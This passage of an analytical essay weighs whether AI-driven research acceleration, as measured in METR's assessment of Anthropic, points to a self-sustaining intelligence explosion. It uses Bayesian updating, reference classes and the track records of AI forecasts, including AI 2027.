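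Self-reported gains from AI tools are lower outside Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubted even that estimate.

The test scores may also exaggerate progress because they cover well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In an earlier study listed in METR's *Notes*, about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, were not good enough for the people who maintain the software. But this gap between passing tests and producing usable code could create a false appearance of acceleration only if it had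 grown since October 2025.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of a major one that would stop progress within twelve months. This finding is the most relevant to the explosion claim, because the loop would fade only if something slowed it. It is also one of the least secure, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in its final view.

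### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too.

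An outsider can collect the scores of Anthropic's released models and see whether they have been rising faster, but has to trust METR about the scores of the unreleased models, the role of training compute, the 80 per cent figure and the search for bottlenecks. Even seeing all the evidence might not settle these questions, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled.

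There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment for this work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports. Anthropic removed evidence but let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. The greater danger is therefore an honest mistake that outsiders cannot find. METR depended on Anthropic for its data and worked most closely with two of the company's researchers, so both organisations could have made the same mistake. A second group with the same access could check for such mistakes.

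Other tests use only public information. In August 2026 two METR researchers, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked at public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. METR has also sorted human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can inspect such records, but they don't include whatever companies keep private.

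Public data can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate could have risen because Anthropic's share of the total was rising, even if neither company's growth sped up.

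Suppose one company earns 10 million dollars and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it earned most of the revenue. This is a better test than combined growth, and he stated it before the answer was known.

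### Anthropic's own figures

Companies have published their own measures of AI's role in research, and these have changed quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase supports the assistance claim more than the acceleration claim, because AI can take over a task without doing it faster or better than people did. According to thezvi, Todd has extrapolated the company's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones, which seems unlikely.

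Anthropic had also reported the eightfold rise in merged code. The company warned in *When AI builds itself* that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning well before November. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research, and in May METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence of the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

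METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. METR's own November assessment did too. A reader who discounted Anthropic's conclusion for this reason should also discount METR's, though by less, since METR was judging somebody else's work.

In another risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied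 a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report on the whole understated the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In September Anthropic again said that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up, while its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5. These numbers hardly differ from METR's "around twice", which has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to distinguish a speed-up just under two from one just over two. Speed-ups of 1.9 and 2.1 are almost the same evidence about the probability of an explosion, but the distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which ties precautions to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models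 of mid-July were low, but thought that the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks". That report could add evidence if it includes data that METR could not publish, but it would not be a second measurement if it only repeats the conclusion from the same data.

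### How strong the loop would have to be

A speed-up says how fast progress is now. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much further progress each improvement causes. Suppose human work produces 60 units of progress, the better AI that results adds 40 per cent of that, or 24 units, those add another 9.6, and so on. The total approaches 100 units and stops there. If s is the strength of the loop, meaning the further progress that each unit brings about, then

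total progress = progress from human work × (1 + s + s² + …) = progress from human work / (1 − s)

This holds while s is below 1. When s is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the last, so the sum grows without limit.

The technology writer Ramez Naam has estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means s, his estimate implies that s is between 0.1 and 0.2 today. In that case, 60 units of human work would lead to a total of only 67 to 75 units.

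METR didn't estimate s, but its figures allow a rough comparison with Naam's estimate. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. In the simple model, that makes s 0.4, and the loop would need to be 2.5 times stronger to reach 1, the point at which it sustains itself. METR's low figure of 1.3 gives an s of about 0.18, which would make Naam right. Its high figure of 3 gives about 0.53, still well short of 1. The METR result suggests a stronger loop than Naam's estimate does but doesn't rule his estimate out.

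This comparison may underestimate s, because better AI takes time to produce its own improvements and part of the effect of this year's models will show up only next year. It would overestimate s if some of the speed-up came from a one-time change, such as giving every researcher a team of AI agents. The model also keeps s constant, although the explosion claim is largely about whether s will rise as AI takes over more of the research.

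*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a more detailed calculation that Whitfill and Cunningham wrote with seven other economists. They divide the overall feedback from AI to AI research into separate effects and ask whether together these are strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration". The most uncertain effect is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computers.

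Their calculation does not settle the question. They call the values they chose "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also list further data that companies could release to narrow the range.

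METR's assessment came out more than three months after Whitfill and Cunningham's calculation, and it bears on the effect they were least sure about. It makes a very weak effect less likely, at least at one company and on tasks that a computer can grade. It doesn't show whether the effect will grow or shrink with later models, so an acceleration that dies out is still as possible in their calculation as before. Whitfill and Cunningham both work at METR, so their caution and METR's are not fully independent.

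### An update with three hypotheses

The effect of METR's result on a reader's credences depends on how probable that result was under each hypothesis. The illustrative probabilities used here are 5 per cent with no loop, 40 per cent with a fading loop and 60 per cent with a self-sustaining one. The starting credences in the table are also illustrative. The updated credence in each hypothesis is its starting credence multiplied by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products across all three hypotheses, which here is 31.5 per cent.

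| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of the result | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Fading loop | 60% | 40% | 24% | 76% |
| Self-sustaining loop | 10% | 60% | 6% | 19% |

The result makes it very unlikely that there is no loop, but it barely helps distinguish a fading loop from a self-sustaining one, because a fading loop can also double the pace of research once. A fading loop was six times as probable as a self-sustaining one before the result and is still four times as probable after it.

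The credence in a self-sustaining loop has still almost doubled, mainly because "no loop" lost most of its share to the other two hypotheses. Someone who had started with only 2 per cent on "no loop", 84 on a fading loop and 14 on a self-sustaining one would end at 20 per cent for the self-sustaining loop, a rise of six points instead of nine. This helps explain why two informed people can agree about how strong the evidence is, yet one treats METR's result as a shock and the other as a small correction.

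The rule about absent evidence also applies here. If METR had looked just as hard and found no such acceleration, the first reader's credence in a self-sustaining loop should have fallen from 10 per cent to just under 6. A believer who would not have lowered their credence in that case was not justified in raising it when METR did find acceleration.

The 5 per cent has to cover every way METR could have reported this result without any loop, such as understated early scores, tuning to the tests or an error hidden by the redactions. A more suspicious reader might put it at 15 per cent. The credence in "no loop" would then end at 13 per cent instead of 5, and the credence in a self-sustaining loop at 17 per cent instead of 19. For the explosion claim, trust in the result matters less than the ratio between 60 and 40, which even unlimited unredacted data about 2026 would not determine precisely.

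METR had already considered the staff polls, interviews and test scores in reaching its judgement, so someone who has revised their view because of that judgement should not revise it again because of the polls' twelvefold figure.

### Results that would separate the two loops

To tell a fading loop from a self-sustaining one, people need to measure how the speed-up itself changes. The table shows the predictions each side might record now for the end of 2027.

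| Measurement | If the loop is fading | If it sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| METR's comparison with the pace before October 2025, repeated at Anthropic | about two or three times as fast | at least four times as fast |
| Pace of research while the supply of computers stays the same | levels off | keeps rising |
| Loss of pace in teams that work without AI tools, for each new generation of models | similar each time | larger each time |
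| Acceleration on messy tasks | much smaller than on tasks a computer can grade | catches up |

The simplest test would be to repeat METR's comparison, as long as METR keeps the same tests and method or recalculates the earlier figure with the new ones. Suppose the probability of a fourfold pace by late 2027 is 50 per cent if the loop sustains itself, 10 per cent if it is fading and almost zero if there is no loop. Observing that pace would raise the first reader's credence in a self-sustaining loop from 19 per cent to about 55 per cent. Otherwise, it would fall only to between 11 and 12 per cent, because a self-sustaining loop can also start slowly, with a long first doubling.

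The supply of computers is harder to hold steady, since companies keep buying more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the present acceleration, but training compute was still growing. A shortage of chips or electricity that stopped this growth would create a natural experiment. If progress kept accelerating anyway, the theory that researchers have to wait for large experiments would lose much of its support.

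Full automation of research would not by itself show that AI self-improvement is accelerating. An AI system could design its successor without any help even in a fading loop, where each successor improves on the last by less. METR's interviews suggest that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers more than it replaces them, with signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. METR's *Notes* include a forecast from February 2026 by Thomas Kwa, whose simple model predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. People will be able to check the forecast because it gives a date and a number, but even if it is right, they will still have to measure whether research is speeding up or slowing down.

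## Past cases and the record of forecasts

A forecast such as Kwa's comes from a model of how AI research works. Psychologists call this the inside view, because the forecaster reasons from the mechanism of the case itself. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores the mechanism and looks at how similar cases turned out.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a team. Each member guessed how long it would take, and all the guesses were between eighteen months and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar projects had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess but hadn't thought to use it. The team finished the book eight years later.

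The outside view works best when there are many similar cases, as in car insurance. It accounts for delays and mistakes that planners don't foresee. The inside view is better for noticing when a case differs from the others. If Kahneman's team had only been revising a finished book, the record for new books would have misled them. Bayes' rule can combine the two views, using similar cases to set the starting credence and evidence about the mechanism to change it.

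But forecasters have to decide which past cases count as similar. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In 2015 nobody knew whether Greece would leave the euro, and no country ever had. A forecaster could treat the case as a possible failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each of these reference classes has its own success rate, and their records don't show which one to use.

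### Three reference classes for the explosion claim

One obvious class is earlier predictions that machine intelligence was near. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled it by searching the online literature. Only 95 predictions gave a timeline, so the class leaves out everyone who considered the question but declined to name a date.

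The predictions that had come due by then had failed. This is a good reason to distrust the next confident date, but it is little evidence about whether machine intelligence will ever arrive. Every predicted date before 2040 will have been wrong whether it arrives in 2040 or never. The predictions also concern human-level AI, whose arrival is only the first premise of Chalmers's argument. The record contains no cases in which such a machine existed and then failed to improve itself.

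Technologies with a feedback loop resemble AI self-improvement more closely. A forecaster has to compile a list of them by hand, and a short list might include four. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools, programmers use compilers to build better compilers, and engineers use computers to design faster chips. All four loops helped to produce long periods of improvement, but none led to runaway improvement, and people did much of the work in each.

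The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for turning such a record into a probability. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases:

probability of a success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no runaway loops in four cases, the rule gives a probability of 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If the forecaster adds the nuclear chain reaction, which does run away in a bomb, there is one success in five cases and the probability rises to 2/7, or 29 per cent. Another forecaster may leave it out because neutrons multiply without getting better at multiplying. Adding forty more loops from engineering history that didn't run away to the original four could instead lower the probability to about 2 per cent. The result depends more on which cases the forecaster includes, and how many, than on the world.

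Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, prefers a third class of past cases, large changes in the growth rate of the world economy. By his rough figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth sped up nearly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If another change of similar size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson expects AI to cause such a change, probably in the form of computer copies of human brains.

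This class has only two measured jumps, and Hanson chose them by looking for where growth had changed most. A list of everything people once expected to transform the economy would be much longer and include many disappointments. Armstrong and colleagues tested the pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Without large coal reserves, Europe might have industrialised much later, and the ancient Greeks might conceivably have done so much earlier. If such accidents could have moved the dates by centuries, the dates are a poor basis for predicting the next jump. Moore's law does better on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change to history that would have broken it.

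Their test weakens Hanson's timing more than his main point. Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so nobody can rule out another jump by saying that the economy always follows its trend. But farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took generations, so neither jump is a precedent for an explosion within a short time.

A forecaster can use all of these classes, since they bear on different parts of the claim. Failed predictions show how much to trust a predicted date, engineering loops show how often feedback runs away, and the growth eras show that very large accelerations can happen. Together they leave a wide range of reasonable starting credences, and anyone who offers a precise one based on a single class is hiding its dependence on the choice of that class.

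### What made past predictions good or bad

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to judge predictions before they came due, so they sorted them by type and by method. A forecaster may give a date, describe what would follow if some condition were met, claim that a plan would work, or point out a problem with an approach. The forecast may be based on a causal model, an extrapolated trend, the outside view, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. Many forecasters combine several of these methods without saying so.

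In this scheme, Good's intelligence explosion is a conditional prediction backed by a philosophical argument. His forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century rested on his own judgement. The growth equation is a causal model, so people can test each part of it. Extending a curve of revenue or test scores requires assuming only that whatever drives the curve will continue.

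Psychologists have found that experts do well at tasks that they repeat often, can break into parts and get quick feedback on. Predicting when AI will arrive has almost none of these features. Armstrong and colleagues found only one clear point in its favour, which is that everyone expects some errors. They recommend splitting the problem into parts and building a model, since a simple model designed by experts often predicts better than the experts themselves.

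Experts' predictions of when AI would arrive resembled those of non-experts. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and this was as common among experts as among non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

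They found no evidence of a difference between experts and non-experts. This doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate, because a standard deviation measures how much people disagree, and a group can agree closely and still be wrong. Still, if the experts had known something useful about the date, their predictions should have been closer together than everyone else's.

The same study shows that credentials can badly mislead. In 1955 four leading scientists, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this estimate would have looked like the most reliable one available at the time, but it was far off. Ten years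 later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and correctly predicted that its early successes would give way to disappointment.

The researchers selected these two famous cases, so the cases don't show that outsiders usually beat experts. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could still write that no machine had mastered the Dartmouth tasks, but language models have since made that statement hard to defend for one of them, the use of language. The study is best read as a record of how people predicted AI when they had almost no feedback, whereas forecasters now get some every year.

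### Recent forecasts, too slow and too fast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, including experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due. On questions about three AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3 per cent likely.

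The participants expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The true figure was 0.01 million, so the participants were not simply pessimistic about technology. There are also only four AI results, and they tend to rise together, so they count for less than four independent mistakes.

A newer survey by the same institute, held in November and December 2025, had a similar result. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that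 the test contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but two extra problems are weak evidence about the overall pace of AI progress.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

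| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
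| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They were nearly right about mathematics and research problems, but they underestimated AI's progress in security and its revenue, and overestimated its progress in programming and public concern about it. Confident individuals have missed by more. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that proves theorems as competently as he does, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* lists his forecast as false and lists Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any single human within a year as mostly false. People therefore do not always underestimate AI.

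### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence by the end of that year. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had made the story as plausible as they could for its level of detail. He accepted that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. The timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

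*AI 2027* included enough figures for people to check its story as events unfolded. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the story, reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85, while OpenAI's revenue of about 20 billion dollars a year slightly exceeded the predicted 18 billion.

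The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. Averaging all fifteen together would have given 75 per cent. Progress on one measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete, was either 104 or 66 per cent of the predicted pace, because the graph the authors originally shared contained an error.

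AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 per cent as a working figure. The increase does not mean that AI sped up between the two gradings, because the group had also dropped some outdated predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. The group also acknowledged clear misses, such as the story's claim that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

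It would be better if someone other than the forecaster graded the predictions. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions from the 1990s, and found that the predictions were surprisingly good but Kurzweil's assessment of himself was very inaccurate. *AI 2027* at least has a published spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so a sceptic can recalculate the average.

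If progress ran at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of in 2027. The authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both calculations assume that only the story's speed is wrong. The results for 2025 can't support that assumption, because the story's intelligence explosion starts later. One would expect test scores and revenue to rise even if the self-improvement loop were fading.

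A more relevant prediction is that AI would speed up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's headline figure for Anthropic is also 1.9, but removing causes other than AI lowers it to about 1.6. On this measure the story seems somewhat ahead of reality, though METR's margin of error is wide enough that it could be on schedule.

Other forecasts of an intelligence explosion also remain unresolved. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts from 2024. It gives verdicts on some of the nearer predictions but marks an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as "Pending".

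### Why skill at short forecasts may not carry over

The 2022 tournament offers a partial check on whether people who predict next year's test scores well can also be trusted about an intelligence explosion, because participants estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 as well. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was neither consistently more nor consistently less worried than the rest.

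Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what high scores mean. Lifland differs in this way from Ege Erdil, one of the critics who called the stories of doom unfalsifiable. Erdil expects human-level machines to take decades longer than Lifland does, largely because he thinks the tests are a poor guide to progress towards them.

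Success at short-range forecasting may also be a poor guide to who is right about the explosion claim. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Most things change slowly or steadily over a year or two, so people who assume this get good scores. The explosion claim is that a trend will bend sharply upwards. Even if the claim is true, a forecaster who never expects such bends would have an excellent record until this one came, much better than that of a forecaster who always expects them.

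Evidence about forecasts over decades is scarce, because somebody has to record the forecasts and then wait to check them. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. So expertise can help with long-range forecasts, but whether it does depends on the subject. The nuclear specialists could learn from the several countries that had acquired weapons before 1988, while AI specialists do not yet have a past intelligence explosion to study.

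Short-range forecasting errors are still useful for judging the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for AGI. If the institute's experts keep underestimating test scores, a reader has some reason to move the experts' dates earlier, including that one. But the errors do not show whether each improvement will make the next one easier.

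### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their reason is that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability, and all three fail for this question.

1. They can count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened.
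2. They can calculate from a theory. Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts and extending the pattern with the help of physics, but AI has no comparable theory.
3. They can rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12 per cent or more, while the lower quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

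A forecaster's record can't show that the third method is reliable, because someone could greatly exaggerate tiny risks without the record revealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. To be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

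The argument does not apply to the assistance and acceleration claims. People can measure both, and AI as Normal Technology accepts forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the outcome is clearly defined. The three objections apply to the explosion claim to different degrees. Forecasters have reference classes and a theory to work from, but the reference classes lead to different forecasts, and published estimates of the theory's most important ratio fall on both sides of the threshold.

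The problem with tiny probabilities matters much less, because the serious dispute is over larger ones. Suppose a type of event happens 5 per cent of the time, and one forecaster says 5 per cent while another says 20. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. After 25 independent forecasts, the first forecaster has about a 97 per cent chance of scoring better. The explosion claim cannot be tested this way because nobody has 25 events that resemble it.

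Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an exact figure such as 7 per cent would claim too much, but that doesn't mean a decision-maker can do without probabilities. In the earlier example, leaving false alarms aside, the foundation's study was worth its cost if the explosion claim had at least a 0.67 per cent chance of being true. A foundation that turns the study down when it has no better use for the money acts as if the chance were lower than that, while one that funds it acts as if the chance were at least that high. Either way it makes an assumption about the chance, which other people will find harder to question if it doesn't write down a number.

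In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk impossible to estimate, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase it, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. They advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and still do some good if the risk is negligible. A reader objected under the essay that the risk could also be high, and that such policies should do some good in that case too.

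Their demand for justification is stronger when a policy takes something away from people. A government that bans a product owes the people who lose by the ban a better explanation than one forecaster's hunch. This standard applies to the use of force, and private readers don't need to meet it before judging how likely a claim is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers use other ways of describing uncertainty alongside probabilities.

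One such way is to give a range and see whether the decision changes within it. Suppose an official can say only that the explosion claim has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of being true. A study that breaks even at 0.67 per cent is worth funding anywhere in that range. But the range doesn't settle whether to impose a ban on further development that breaks even at 10 per cent, and the official needs better evidence about the loop before using the range to justify either choice.

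## What it tells us when a claim is called improbable or lunatic

Many people who reject the intelligence explosion claim call it nonsense, fantasy or a religion, without giving a probability or a range. Someone who knows less about AI has to work out what these critics mean before deciding how much to lower their own credence in the claim.

### Four things a dismissal can mean

Someone who calls a claim nonsense may mean any of the following:

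- The claim is very probably false.
- There is too little evidence to discuss it usefully.
- It does not deserve time or money.
- The people who believe it are not worth listening to.

People who call a claim improbable often also call it lunatic or a low priority, but none of these judgements implies the others. Toby Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, but that one was credible enough to justify preparing now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that AI might match human intelligence and pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. This decision about priorities gives a reader little reason to change their estimate of how likely those outcomes are.

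In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared people who plan for superintelligence to someone who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He also complained of their "evangelical conviction". A commenter who works on AI safety, and who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, asked Newport which of three things he believed: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is almost certainly more than twenty years away, or that it is possible within twenty years but still not worth discussing. The commenter disagreed with all three, but needed a different argument against each. He added that if thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, a lecture on fences would make sense.

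People also reject claims that only resemble the one at issue. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) responds to Altman's remark that the world is already in the singularity. Someone can agree that the singularity has not begun and still expect an intelligence explosion by 2030.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls how NASA managers dismissed a warning the day before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets said that cold weather could make the seals fail, and they recommended waiting. One manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April". These remarks showed contempt and impatience, but they were not evidence about how the seals would behave in the cold.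 The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members.

Price's principle is that the more damage a failure could do, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. He accuses the journal *Nature* of forgetting this in a 2023 editorial that called talk of extinction by AI "fearmongering" and suggested that it helps technology firms. Such talk may well help them, but it would do so whether or not the danger was real, so the firms' interest is poor evidence either way. Price's principle, like the foundation's calculation, is about what to investigate, not how probable the danger is.

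### What Sumpter meant by "nonsense"

David Sumpter, whose guest post started the argument with Häggström, used the word in several of these senses. The post, *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013), is friendlier than its title suggests. Sumpter enjoyed the texts he was criticising and found no logical errors in them, but he called them nonsense because they were "not related to any sense data".

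Sumpter tells a story in which someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and imagines vehicles that need no horses, then vehicles that fly, then a bomb that could destroy a city. The neighbours call this nonsense. Sumpter thinks they are right to dismiss the predictions, even though they came true, because a chariot is almost no evidence for flying bombers. It is much better evidence that somebody could build a four-wheeled wagon.

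The neighbours gave good advice, partly for a reason Sumpter does not mention. Nobody in Mesopotamia could have done anything about the bombs, even if they had been certain of them. Bringing in the harvest made as much sense at a credence of 99 per cent as at one in a million, so we cannot tell from the advice how probable the bombs were. The waggon and the bomber were also compatible, since people eventually built both, so showing that the waggon was more probable does not show how improbable the bomber was.

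Sumpter then wrote that he did not know whether the intelligence explosion "is true or not". In the discussion under Häggström's reply, he explained that he had in mind someone allocating research money who says a subject "sounds like nonsense", meaning it has little empirical grounding. Häggström welcomed this as a milder position. He pointed out that climate research received at least a thousand times as much money as research on intelligence explosions, and suggested sparing a little for the latter. Sumpter answered that a model's probability tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer, and that a factor of a thousand is therefore small.

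With that answer, Sumpter returned to claiming that an explosion had a low probability, but his argument fails. When data are scarce, many models remain plausible and each has a small probability. The probability of an explosion, however, is the sum of the probabilities of all the models that predict one, and Sumpter had said that some of his plausible models did. If there were a hundred equally plausible models and thirty led to an explosion, its probability would be 30 per cent, even though each model had a probability of only 1 per cent.

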